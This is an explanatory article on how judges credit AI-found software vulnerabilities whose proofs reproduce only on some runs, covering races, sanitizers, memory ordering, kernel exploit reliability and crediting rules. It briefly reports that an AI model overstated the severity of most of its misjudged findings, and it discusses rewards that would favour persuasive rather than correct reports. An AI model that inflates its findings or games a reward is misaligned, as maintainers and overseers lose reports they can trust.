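# Crediting AI-found software bugs that do not reproduce every time

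## Proving a vulnerability by running it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never meant to allow, such as revealing private data or running the attacker's own code. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. If a photo viewer crashes on a damaged file, for example, the crash is a security problem only if someone can exploit the underlying mistake. People have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-generated inputs until one of them breaks it. Large language models now do much of this work, and they produce findings faster than anyone can check them.

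People who receive AI-generated bug reports commonly ask for a proof they can run. The judge, which may be a maintainer, a bounty programme operator or a scoring script, runs the proof and checks whether the failure occurs. This works for a bug that appears on every run, but some real bugs appear on one run in five, or one in a thousand, because they depend on timing, on where data is in memory, or on the machine and its settings. How to judge a proof of such a bug is partly a question about evidence and partly one about incentives, since bug hunters, human or AI, may come to look for whatever judges will credit.

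### One overflow, from input to report

The judge runs what security researchers call a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) define it in *SoK* as "an input that triggers abnormal execution". *SoK* is about the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for autonomous bug-finding systems that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Some bugs need a sequence of actions rather than a single input, so a PoV can also be a small program that carries out the sequence.

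A harness is the code that passes an input to the code under test. In libFuzzer, the LLVM compiler project's fuzzing tool, a harness is a single function that receives a block of bytes and its length and passes both to the code under test. LLVM asks authors to make the harness as deterministic as possible because the fuzzer calls it repeatedly in the same process with different inputs.

Pigweed, an open-source collection of software for small devices, includes a teaching example a few lines long. The function under test checks whether the input has at least three bytes and starts with "FUZ". If so, it compares one more byte with the letter Z, but it mistakenly reads that byte from the position equal to the input's length. Programmers count positions from zero, so the input "FUZ" occupies positions 0, 1 and 2, and the function reads one byte of memory outside the input, at position 3.

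A buffer overflow occurs when a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for some piece of data. Writing is usually more dangerous than reading because it can replace data that the rest of the program relies on. A sample program from Microsoft copies ten bytes into a nine-byte buffer, but real overflows can be much larger. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Code tool to find a bug from 2003 that made the Linux kernel write 1,056 bytes into a 112-byte buffer.

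On an ordinary build of the Pigweed example, "FUZ" will most likely have no visible effect. The stray byte holds whatever happened to be there, and unless that is the letter Z, the function returns and the program carries on. The mistake therefore goes unnoticed on most runs, even though it occurs on every one. A sanitizer can expose it. Sanitizers are checks that the compiler builds into a program to stop it and print a report when it misuses memory. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which typically makes a program run at about half its normal speed. It halts at the first error by design. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* explains that corrupted memory leaves the program in an inconsistent state, so any later reports could be misleading.

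A tutorial from Google shows the report for a function much like Pigweed's. The first line gives the error, a "heap-buffer-overflow" (the heap is the memory that a program borrows and returns as it runs), and the address where it happened. The next line records a read of one byte. The chain of calls follows, listing the faulty function, with its file and line number, and then the harness that called it. Before it exits, libFuzzer saves the bytes that triggered the error to a file, which is the PoV. Anyone who runs the same build on that file should get the same report. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, attaches such a file to every issue it reports, and Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues* advises developers to make sure they can reproduce a bug reliably before they try to fix it.

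The details of the report matter to a judge as much as the crash itself. When a program accesses memory it has already freed, AddressSanitizer prints three stack traces, one each for the bad access, the freeing of the memory and its original allocation. The judge can compare these traces with the written claim to check whether the program failed how and where the finder described.

LLVM states that AddressSanitizer "does not produce false alarms". Even if that is right, its report shows only that the program misused memory at a certain line, and a judge may also want to know whether an attacker could exploit the error. The AI Cyber Challenge gave a proof of vulnerability (PoV) fewer points than a patch because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a PoV only proves that the bug exists. Many real bugs can turn out not to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports on its Firefox browser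 over two weeks in early 2026. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says that Mozilla issued 22 CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and that the other 90 or so reports concerned bugs without security consequences.

### Why the model's word is not enough

A language model can describe a nonexistent bug as confidently and in as much detail as a real one. The report names a real function and line and traces a plausible path from the input to the fault, but leaves out a check in another file that makes the fault impossible. Writing such a report takes almost no effort, while refuting it requires somebody who knows the code to follow the path and find that check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* calls this an "asymmetric cost" that falls on the maintainers.

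The best documented case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), counted about a fifth of that year's security submissions as AI "slop", and by early July only about 5% of the year's submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project closed its bounty programme on 1 February 2026. In the announcement, excerpted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained of the mental toll and the time it sometimes took to debunk a bad report.

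The case for execution should not rest on slop, though, because most of the slop has gone. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that by April almost every report showed signs of AI help and most were very good. About 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. But reports were also arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and in May Stenberg put the average at more than one a day, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports for July, a break that Stenberg (2026) describes with evident relief in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Better reports had made their shortage of time worse, because maintainers cannot dismiss a good report at a glance.

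Something similar happened with Firefox. While people at Anthropic were validating and submitting the first vulnerability Claude had found in it, the model found fifty more crashing inputs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* says the volume was manageable because the reports came with minimal test cases, which let engineers quickly verify and reproduce each issue. With a PoV, a machine can do most of the checking that a person would otherwise have to do.

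A model can also check the bugs before any person is involved. In a comment that InfoQ reports, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, described pipelines in which one pass of a model proposes bugs and a second discards those it cannot reproduce in any way. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it also discards a real bug that happens not to appear during the second pass, and no person will learn that the pipeline dropped it.

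An experienced maintainer can confirm some bugs by reading a good explanation, without running anything. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, says that most of the reports now reaching its security list are correct. But the list has gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, so the experts are short of time to read them.

An automatic score has no expert to fall back on. Anthropic compared several of its models by giving each one attempt at roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source code and grading the crashes by severity. Nobody could have graded that many attempts by reading written arguments. Proof by execution matters even more when accepted findings are used as a reward in training. If the reward depended on how persuasive a report was, training would produce persuasive reports and might not make the model better at finding bugs. There is already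 some sign that models overrate the severity of their own findings. In a sample of 27 findings by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, 14 had the wrong severity, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that 13 of those 14 overstated it. The sample is small, but such one-sided errors are hard to attribute to chance. Running a bug does not settle its severity either, but it gives the judge one fact that does not depend on the model's own account.

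### Reproduction rates and crediting rules

A crediting rule decides whether a submitted finding earns points, money or training reward. When the rule depends on running a PoV, the most important quantity is the reproduction rate, p, which is the probability that one run of the proof in a stated environment shows the bug. The environment is the hardware, operating system, build options, settings and load under which the judge runs the proof. It has to be part of the definition because p can change with it. The Pigweed overflow, for example, has p = 1 on a build with AddressSanitizer and p close to zero on a build without it. The reproduction rate does not measure how dangerous the bug is.

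Under a strict crediting rule, the judge accepts the proof only if every run produces the failure. Under a retry rule, the judge accepts it if at least one of several runs does. Under a statistical rule, the judge accepts it if the number of failures in a series of runs reaches a threshold. The judge sets that threshold beforehand to keep the chances of a wrong verdict within stated limits.

Suppose two bugs in the same server program let an attacker overwrite the same memory with the same consequences, so any sensible reviewer would rate them equally severe. One is an overflow whose proof works on every run (p = 1). The other is a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order in which concurrent operations happen, and its proof works on one run in five (p = 0.2). A judge who runs each proof once will always credit the overflow but has only a 20% chance of crediting the race. If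 the runs are independent, a strict rule that requires three successes in three runs still always credits the overflow, but it credits the race with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. A retry rule that requires only one success in ten runs credits the race about 89% of the time, because the probability that all ten runs fail is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11.

The server is in the same danger throughout. An attacker who can try again as often as he likes is, moreover, in much the same position as the judge with the retry rule, and for him a bug that works one time in five may be quite good enough. (If a failed attempt brings down the server or raises an alarm, he is less well placed.)

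The race's low reproduction rate also causes trouble after the verdict. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to validate a patch, which is to rebuild the program, run the PoV again and confirm that it no longer triggers the failure. One run without a failure is good evidence that a patch fixed the overflow, but a patch that changed nothing would pass the same test for the race four times in five.

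Retrying a submission many times makes the judge less likely to reject a real bug but more likely to credit a false one. Programs often fail for reasons unrelated to the claimed vulnerability, such as a shortage of memory, an expired time limit or a defect in the harness. Suppose such a spurious failure occurs on one run in fifty and the judge accepts any failure as proof. Ten runs then give a worthless submission about an 18% chance of credit, and a finder who can submit many times will eventually get credit for one. A strict rule nearly eliminates this risk, but it also rejects nearly every race like the one above.

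The two errors also harm different people. When a judge rejects a real bug, the flaw stays in the software for the next person to find, and its users remain at risk. A false credit wastes the maintainer's afternoon or a bounty payment. Inside a training loop, either error repeats over thousands of submissions with nobody to hear an appeal, so the model will learn from the mistaken verdicts as readily as from the correct ones.

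ClusterFuzz, the system that runs Google's large-scale fuzzing, generally does not report a crash that it cannot reliably reproduce. If such a crash occurs often enough, however, ClusterFuzz may report it under the label "Unreproducible", according to Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes*. In this practice, frequency already counts as evidence in its own right, even when no single run is conclusive.

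## Bugs that depend on timing and memory layout

Because a processor follows its instructions exactly, a program that starts from the same state and receives the same data at the same moments will do the same thing on every run. A PoV supplies the input, but it usually doesn't control the order in which the program's threads run, the addresses where data is stored, or what earlier work has left in memory. A bug that does harm under only some of these conditions can crash a program on one run and have no visible effect on the next, even when the judge uses the same input file.

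### A race between a request and a logout

A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program and shares their memory. Suppose a web server keeps a record in memory, called a session, for each logged-in user, and a table of the sessions' addresses. Thread A handles an ordinary request by looking up the session's address in the table and then writing the time of the request into the session. If the table has no entry for that user, A stops without writing. Thread B handles a logout by removing the session from the table and then freeing its memory, which lets the program use that memory for something else.

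Each thread works correctly alone. The mistake is that nothing stops B from freeing the session while A is still using it. The steps within a thread always come in the same order, but the steps of the two threads can mix in six ways:

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| A looks up, A writes, B removes, B frees | Safe: A finishes before the logout begins |
| A looks up, B removes, A writes, B frees | Safe: the memory still belongs to the session |
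| A looks up, B removes, B frees, A writes | **Use-after-free:** A writes to memory that B has freed |
| B removes, A looks up, A gives up, B frees | Safe: A finds no entry |
| B removes, A looks up, B frees, A gives up | Safe: A finds no entry |
| B removes, B frees, A looks up, A gives up | Safe: A finds no entry |

The race window opens when A looks up the address and closes when A writes to it. Harm occurs only if both of B's steps fall inside the window. That is one order out of six, but the chance of harm is not one in six, because the orders are not equally likely. A's two steps may be a millionth of a second apart, while the logout may come at any time that day. (The usual repair is a lock, which makes B wait until A has finished.)

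Even the harmful order often has no visible effect. Freed memory normally keeps its contents, and the program can still write to it. If no other part of the program has claimed the memory by the time A writes, A changes only unused bytes. Otherwise, A overwrites unrelated data with the time of a request. This might only change the colour of one dot in a picture. If it overwrites a stored address, the program will probably crash, but only when it next uses that address, which may be much later and in a function unrelated to sessions.

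AddressSanitizer, the memory checker from the overflow example, makes this race much easier to detect. It tracks freed memory and will normally stop the program at A's write, whether or not the program has reused the memory. But it does not make the harmful order happen, so on a run where B's steps fall outside the window, the program never touches freed memory and AddressSanitizer reports nothing.

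Some races never misuse memory. *A Formalization of Heisenbugs and Their Causes* (Sallinger, Weissenbacher and Zuleger, 2023) gives a simplified version of a fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose failures killed several cancer patients. One routine stores the operator's choice of beam and intensity, and another reads both settings to prepare the machine. If the operator switches from high-intensity X-rays to a low-energy electron beam, the second routine may run after the beam setting has changed but before the intensity setting has. It then prepares high energy without the filter that X-ray treatment uses. Every read and write goes to valid memory, so AddressSanitizer would report nothing. A judge could catch this bug only with a purpose-written check, such as one that stops the program whenever high energy is on and the filter is off.

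### What differs from one run to the next

The order of steps depends mainly on the scheduler, the part of the operating system that chooses which thread each processor runs. *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of why attacks on the Linux kernel often fail, describes how this works in Linux. Each processor has its own queue of tasks, and the kernel moves tasks from crowded queues to emptier ones, more often when the machine is busy. It can also stop a running process at almost any moment to let another one run. If the kernel stops thread A between its lookup and its write, a race window of a microsecond or two can stay open for several thousand times as long.

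Hardware interrupts add to the variation. When a packet reaches the network card or a timer runs out, a processor pauses its current work to handle the event. The timing of an interrupt depends on things outside the program, such as when another computer sent the packet. Handling the event can also use memory, so an interrupt may change where later data is stored as well as when later steps happen.

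The allocator, the code that gives out memory and takes it back, decides where data goes. The Linux kernel's allocator divides memory into slots of equal size and keeps lists of the free ones. A new list has a predictable order, but a few allocations and frees can shuffle it, so the slot an object gets depends on what other programs did beforehand. Many operating systems also place a program's memory at a random address each time it starts, and some allocators choose randomly among free slots, to make the layout harder for attackers to predict. As a result, an overflow that always writes one byte too far may damage something important on one run and unused space on another.

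Programs sometimes read memory before they have stored anything in it and get whatever value was already there. That value may be zero in a program that has just started and almost anything in one that has been running for a week, so a bug of this kind can stay hidden through many short tests.

A bug can depend on state from earlier in a run even when no memory is corrupted. In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it started, and converting that count introduced an error that grew the longer the system ran. Restarting the system reset the error. The bug was deterministic, but a judge who restarted the system before every test would never have seen it.

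### Tools that disturb the bug

A judge who adds a sanitizer to catch a race also changes the program's timing. AddressSanitizer greatly slows code that constantly reads and writes memory, while a thread waiting for a network reply takes about as long as before. Suppose A's race window lasts two microseconds and B's steps usually come three microseconds after A's lookup, just too late to do harm. If the sanitizer stretches the window to four microseconds without changing B's timing, the harmful order will occur on most runs. The added checks can just as easily prevent the harmful order by delaying B until A has safely finished. AddressSanitizer also changes the memory layout, because it puts guard areas around pieces of data and delays the reuse of freed memory.

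Debuggers, which let a programmer stop a program and inspect it, disturb timing even more, because they can pause one thread while others continue. A debug build can also hide a bug without changing the timing. Uppal (2011) notes in *CMPSCI 691ST Systems*, university lecture notes, that debug mode often clears memory before a program starts, which can remove leftover values that a bug depends on.

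Sometimes adding a single line of code makes a bug disappear. In one example from Sallinger and colleagues, a program squares 10<sup>308</sup>, a number close to the largest that the usual 64-bit format can hold. The result should overflow, and the program checks that it does. With certain compiler settings, however, the processor keeps the result in an 80-bit register, which has room for it, and the check fails. Adding a line to print the result forces the processor to store it in 64 bits, so it overflows as expected and the check passes. The same paper describes a locking algorithm that fails on some processors because one core's writes can reach another core late. Print statements in the right places prevent this, so the bug appears only after the developer has finished testing and removed them.

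If a race never appears in a hundred runs of the sanitizer build, the judge has good evidence about that build but weaker evidence about the version people use.

### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Engineers had names for these bugs long before AI systems began to look for them. The best-known source is *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), written at Tandem, which made computers designed to keep running when parts failed. Gray called a bug that causes a failure on every retry a Bohrbug because it is solid, like Niels Bohr's model of the atom. A Heisenbug, named after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, goes away when somebody looks at it or retries the operation.

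Gray argued that most bugs left in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing and months of use will already have exposed the bugs that fail every time. He checked this against the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process tried the operation again. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. He found one Bohrbug among 132 software faults.

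That result comes from a single, long-tested program, so it is weak grounds for expecting a similar one in new code, or among vulnerabilities in particular. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated that the less predictable bugs made up roughly 20 to 40% of those found in another product after release. Chillarege also complained that the existing definitions caused confusion, which may explain part of the difference.

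Some of the confusion is about the word Heisenbug. Bruce Lindsay, a database researcher at IBM who said he was there when the term was first defined, gave it a narrower meaning in an interview quoted in Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs*. For Lindsay, the essential thing is that "when you look, it goes away", as when a programmer turns on tracing to investigate a failure and the failure stops. Gray noticed this effect too, but his spooler test measured whether a plain retry succeeded. The session race is a Heisenbug by Gray's test, but by Lindsay's definition it is one only if the tools used to study it make it disappear.

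Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, is a broader term. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, write that Mandelbugs "appear to behave chaotically" and that a simple retry may get past them, whereas testers can easily isolate Bohrbugs. A bug is a Mandelbug if a long delay separates the mistake from the failure, or if the rest of the system (the operating system, other programs, the hardware) affects whether the failure happens. The session race meets both conditions, since the scheduler determines the order of steps and the crash may come long after the bad write.

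A bug that depends on a random number is a good test of these definitions. Suppose a program shuffles a list and crashes whenever two particular items end up side by side. The program computes the shuffle from a seed, a starting number it takes from the clock, and 3% of seeds cause the crash. Anyone who records one of those seeds and supplies it again will see the crash every time.

Under Gray's test, the shuffle bug is a Heisenbug if the retry uses a new seed and a Bohrbug if it reuses the old one. Lindsay would presumably not call it a Heisenbug, because writing down the seed does not make the crash go away. Uppal's notes define a Bohrbug as one that occurs consistently under well-defined "(but possibly unknown)" conditions. By that definition, the shuffle bug is a Bohrbug even before anyone has found a seed that triggers it. But nearly every race is then a Bohrbug too, because some exact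 order of steps always triggers it, so the term no longer distinguishes much.

Sallinger and colleagues give the most useful definition. They say a system contains a Heisenbug if one execution can succeed and another can fail on the same inputs. Whether the shuffle bug is a Heisenbug therefore depends on whether the seed counts as an input. Sallinger and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on how the system is modeled. They note that a scheduler may be deterministic, but they model it as nondeterministic because the programmer cannot observe its internal steps. A more detailed model that includes those steps removes the nondeterminism.

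A judge therefore needs to know what stays fixed between runs to interpret a reproduction rate. The shuffle bug has *p* = 0.03 if each run takes its seed from the clock, and *p* = 1 if the proof supplies a bad seed. Both figures are correct, but the second matters more if an attacker can choose the seed.

### From a race window to a reproduction rate

A simple model shows why the reproduction rate of a race can be so low. Let *w* be the length of the race window, and suppose the logout comes at a random moment in some longer period *T* that contains the window. B's two steps are so quick that they count as a single moment. The chance of the harmful order is then

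*w* / *T*.

With a window of two microseconds and a period of ten milliseconds, this is 0.0002, or one run in 5,000.

Pauses can change the figure substantially. Suppose the scheduler pauses thread A at a random point once in every four milliseconds of running, for four milliseconds each time. A pause will land inside the two-microsecond window on only one run in 2,000. But on that run the window stays open for about four of the ten milliseconds, so the logout has a 40% chance of falling inside it. These rare runs add another 0.0002 to the probability, bringing the total to 0.0004, or one run in 2,500. A judge whose test machine is too idle to pause the thread will therefore miss half of the risk.

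In other races, many competing operations could do the harm, not just one logout. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls inside the window is

1 − e<sup>−λ*w*</sup>.

With a two-microsecond window, the chance that the bug appears is about 0.0002 at 100 operations per second and about 0.02 at 10,000. The chance increases in proportion to the rate of operations as long as it remains small.

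The harmful order must also produce an effect that the judge can see. Suppose that one bad write in four in the session race leads to a crash. Then *p* is 0.0001 for a judge who watches an ordinary build for crashes. With AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at the bad write, *p* would be 0.0004 if the sanitizer didn't change the timing, but in practice it will.

Repeating the run helps. If one run shows the bug with probability *p*, it fails to show it with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* independent runs, the chance that none of them shows it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of seeing the bug at least once is

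1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A thousand runs would expose the session race about 33% of the time if *p* = 0.0004, but only about 10% of the time if *p* = 0.0001. Ten thousand runs raise these chances to 98% and 63%, and take a little under three hours at one second per run. A bug that appears on average once in a hundred runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in any given hundred, although people often expect to see it.

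The formula holds only if the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of the next. Gray's paper describes an extreme case of dependence. Some fault-tolerant computers run two processors in lockstep, both executing the same instructions at the same time, so a programming bug makes both fail in the same way. The second processor protects against broken hardware but not against a Heisenbug. A judge who restores the same saved machine state before every run, with the same seed and nearly the same timing, may likewise be repeating a single trial many times.

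Some bugs appear only on certain machines, so repeated runs on one machine can miss them. Suppose a bug appears in each run with probability *p* = 0.02 on half of the judge's machines and never appears on the others, so that its average rate is 0.01. If the judge picks a machine at random for each of 100 runs, the chance of seeing the bug at least once is 63%. If the judge picks one machine at random and makes all 100 runs there, the chance drops to 43%, and more runs on that machine cannot raise it above 50%.

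### Seventeen kernel bugs, 5,000 runs each

Zeng and colleagues measured how much timing and memory layout matter. They collected public exploits, programs that use a bug to take control of a system, for 17 real vulnerabilities in how the Linux kernel manages its heap. They put each bug back into version 4.15 of the kernel and prepared a version of its exploit without the measures that exploit writers take to improve reliability. They ran each exploit 5,000 times in an otherwise idle virtual machine (a simulated computer) and 5,000 times while a web server benchmark kept the processors about 81% busy.

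On the idle system, six of the 17 basic exploits worked more than 90% of the time, while nine worked on about a third of runs or fewer. The lowest rate was 0.04%, or two successes in 5,000. On the busy system only two stayed above 90%, and ten fell below 8%. Some examples show how unevenly the load affected them (a double free means that the program frees the same memory twice):

| Bug | Type | Success when idle | Success when busy |
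|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-8824 | Use-after-free | 97.64% | 93.70% |
| CVE-2016-8655 | Use-after-free | 96.06% | 0.28% |
| CVE-2017-8890 | Double free | 51.96% | 6.14% |
| CVE-2017-7184 | Out-of-bounds write | 33.51% | 5.37% |
| CVE-2017-15649 | Use-after-free | 13.82% | 18.34% |

A judge who tested CVE-2016-8655 on a quiet machine would conclude that the bug reproduces reliably, while one who used a busy machine would conclude that the claim was false. Load did not always lower an exploit's success rate, though. The exploit for CVE-2017-15649 worked slightly more often on the busy system.

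Zeng and colleagues monitored the exploits and traced their unreliability to four causes. One is that the initial state of the heap is unknown, because other processes have already shuffled the lists of free slots. This matters most for out-of-bounds bugs, where the exploit needs a particular object to be right beside the one that overflows. Each of the five out-of-bounds exploits succeeded in at most about a third of runs on an idle system and less than 8% on a busy one. The overflow may happen every time, as it did in the "FUZ" example, but the harm still depends on what is next to the overflowing object.

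A second cause is the movement of tasks between processors. Each processor takes memory from its own list of free slots, so an exploit that frees an object on one processor and then moves to another will not get the same slot back. If the scheduler runs another process before the exploit reclaims the slot, that process can also take it. In the group of 256-byte slots, the kernel performed about one heap operation per second on each processor on the idle system and almost 58,000 on the busy system, or one every 17 microseconds on average. The remaining cause is that the kernel delays some work to save time. If the memory error occurs in this delayed work, the exploit cannot determine exactly when the damage will occur, and waiting longer to be safe gives other processes more time to interfere.

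These are success rates for taking control of the kernel, which is harder than crashing it. Zeng and colleagues counted a run as complete when the exploit either succeeded or caused a kernel panic, an emergency stop after a fatal error. Many of the failed attempts may therefore have ended in a crash that a judge would accept as proof of a bug. A PoV that only has to crash the kernel could reproduce much more often than the exploits in the table succeeded.

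The rates also depend on the exploit. The basic exploit for CVE-2016-0728 succeeded on 1.48% of idle runs, but Zeng and colleagues' most reliable version succeeded on 100%. They warn that overworked developers may put off fixing vulnerabilities that seem very unreliable to trigger. A developer who had seen only the basic exploit might well have put off fixing this one.

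## Bugs that appear only in some environments

In 2012 the security researcher Rafal Wojtczuk found that several operating systems mishandled an instruction that returns control from the kernel to an ordinary program. The mistake, CVE-2012-0217, let a program take over the kernel on Intel processors but was harmless on AMD processors. Both run the same software, but when the return address is invalid, an AMD processor reports the error after it has given up the kernel's privileges, and an Intel processor reports it just before. A proof of this bug could therefore work on every run on an Intel machine and never work on a judge's AMD server.

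A bug is environment-dependent if its reproduction rate, *p*, differs between environments. It is random if it appears on only some runs within a single environment. Many bugs are both, including most of the kernel exploits that Zeng and colleagues ran on idle and busy systems. Wojtczuk's bug is almost purely environment-dependent, with *p* near 1 on one make of processor and *p* = 0 on the other, where no number of runs will show it.

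### A flag that arrives before its data

Some environment-dependent bugs come from the order in which processors read and write memory. Suppose two threads share a piece of data and a flag, both initially 0. The writer thread sets the data to 1, then sets the flag to 1 to signal that the data is ready. The reader thread waits until the flag is 1 and then reads the data. This pattern, called message passing, fails if the reader reads the new flag but the old data. If the data is a user's access level and an administrator has just lowered it, the program may keep granting rights the user no longer has.

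Each thread has two steps, so the scheduler can run them in six possible orders, as in the session race. Here, none of those orders can cause the failure. Whenever the reader finds the flag set, the writer has already stored the data, so the reader should get the new value.

An Arm processor can cause a stale read because it does not always carry out memory operations in the order the program gives them. The writer's two stores may reach the other thread in reverse order, or the reader's processor may fetch the data early, while it is still waiting for the flag. Either is enough. Arm's tutorial *Thread Synchronization Examples* shows 458 stale reads in a million runs on an Arm Neoverse server processor. The remedy is a barrier, an instruction that keeps the memory operations before it from changing places with those after it. With a barrier in each thread, a million runs produced no stale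 reads.

On x86, the family of processors that Intel and AMD make, the pattern works without barriers. Sewell and Flur (2026), in *Relaxed Memory*, report no stale reads in 100 million x86 runs. At the rate in Arm's example there would have been about 45,800, so luck cannot explain the difference. Stores leave an x86 processor in the order in which the program made them. The processor may read ahead internally, but if that would give the reader stale data, it has to discard the work and do it again. Both makers' manuals rule out the stale read. (They do allow a different reordering, in which a thread's read overtakes its own earlier write to another location. Sewell and Flur give a typical count of 14 in a million runs for a test of that kind, so a judge with only x86 machines can still catch some ordering bugs.)

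The rate also differs greatly between Arm chips. Maranget, Sarkar and Sewell (2012), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the ARM and POWER Relaxed Memory Models*, ran the pattern without barriers on four that were current at the time:

| Arm-based chip | Stale reads | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra 2 | 40 million | 3.8 billion | 1.05% |
| Tegra 3 | 138,000 | 16 million | 0.86% |
| A5X | 437,000 | 185 million | 0.24% |
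| APQ8060 | 61,000 | 552 million | 0.011% |

A thousand runs would almost certainly expose the bug on the Tegra 2 but would have only about a one-in-ten chance of exposing it on the APQ8060. With barriers, the same four chips produced no stale reads in more than 91 billion runs. Maranget and colleagues warn that such counts depend heavily on the test program. Their program was written to provoke the failure, and a server that occasionally passes a message may show it far less often.

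An incomplete repair can make the bug rarer without removing it. In one version of the example in Arm's tutorial, there are two pieces of data, and the code that reads them protects only one. The other was stale on 14 runs in a million. A judge who checked this repair with 10,000 runs would have about an 87% chance of seeing no failure and passing it.

### What the compiler does to the order

The order can change before the program reaches any processor, when a compiler translates the source code into instructions. The compiler rearranges code to make it faster, and normally checks only that each thread would still behave correctly by itself. Suppose the reader has already looked at the data once, earlier in the same function. The compiler may reuse that value after the flag check instead of fetching the data again. The program then effectively reads the data before the flag, so x86's stricter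 ordering no longer protects it. In an example from Sewell and Flur, version 8.2 of the GCC compiler for 64-bit Arm swaps the two reads, and the other compilers they show do not. They add that such effects vary with the compiler's version and optimisation level.

Sometimes the source code is correct and the compiler introduces the bug, so reviewing the source cannot reveal it. *Weak Memory Demands Model-based Compiler Testing* (Geeson, 2024) describes a message-passing test with an outcome that the rules of C and C++ forbid. The LLVM compiler turned the test into Arm code for which Arm's rules allow that outcome. Geeson and his colleagues found the bug with a tool that calculates which results a processor may produce.

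Build options can determine whether a flaw is exploitable, even when only one thread is involved. In CVE-2009-1897, a function in the Linux kernel's driver for virtual network devices read data from an address before checking whether the address was null, the value that stands for "no address". Under the rules of C, a compiler may assume that a program never reads from a null address, so GCC removed the check as redundant. Without the check, a local user could take over the kernel. The GCC option -fno-delete-null-pointer-checks keeps such checks, and the kernel developers later made it part of their standard build. A judge who was already building kernels with that option would have rejected a proof that worked on other people's machines.

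### Settings that switch a flaw on

Configuration can determine whether a bug appears, even when the processor and the compiled program stay the same. Version 2.4.49 of the Apache web server had a flaw, CVE-2021-41773, that let a visitor request files outside the folders the server was meant to publish. Apache's usual default settings deny access to those files, so the request failed. Without that protection, the visitor could read the files. If the server was also set to run scripts from the affected folders, the visitor could run commands on it. A judge testing this bug could therefore see a failed request, leaked files or command execution, depending on the server's settings.

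Apache was supposed to refuse such requests even without the extra protection, which was a second line of defence. Version 2.4.49 did not refuse them, so the fault in the two harmful cases was not just the administrator's.

In some AI Cyber Challenge tasks, competitors received a program and a proposed change, and had to find vulnerabilities that the change introduced or revealed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the example of an old flaw in code that the program's settings leave switched off. The proposed change edits only the settings, switching the code on. The flaw then counts for points because an input can now reach it. The faulty lines have not changed, so the points are for the flaw together with the settings that expose it.

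This seems right to me as a matter of evidence too, though it has a cost.

 The judge has to know which settings were in force, and a large program can have hundreds.

### When a hidden factor looks like chance

Suppose a bug appears on every run on 20% of machines and never on the rest, and nobody knows why. A judge who runs the test once on each of twenty machines will see about four failures, and could naturally conclude that the bug is random, with *p* = 0.2. A judge who makes all twenty runs on one machine has an 80% chance of seeing no failures and a 20% chance of seeing twenty.

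Suppose a bug causes a failure every time on one in five machines and never on the others. One judge runs the test once on each of twenty randomly chosen machines, and a second runs it twenty times on a single randomly chosen machine. Both would average four failures if they repeated the exercise many times, but the second learns no more from twenty runs than from one, because every run on the same machine gives the same result. Under a strict rule that requires three failures in three runs, the bug is accepted 20% of the time if the judge uses one machine and 0.8% of the time if he uses three. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a cloud service assigns the same machine to every run or a different one each time.

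If the bug is also random on the machines it affects, some repetition is useful. Let *f* be the share of machines affected and *p* the reproduction rate on those machines. With *k* runs on each of *m* machines, the chance of seeing the bug at least once is

1 − [1 − *f*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)]<sup>*m*</sup>.

For a budget of twenty runs and *f* = 0.2, this gives:

| How the judge spends twenty runs | Bug appears on every run on affected machines | Bug appears on half of runs on affected machines |
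|---|---|---|
| 20 runs on 1 machine | 20% | 20% |
| 5 runs on each of 4 machines | 59% | 58% |
| 1 run on each of 20 machines | 99% | 88% |

The machines must differ in whatever matters to the bug. Twenty identical servers from the same order may count as one.

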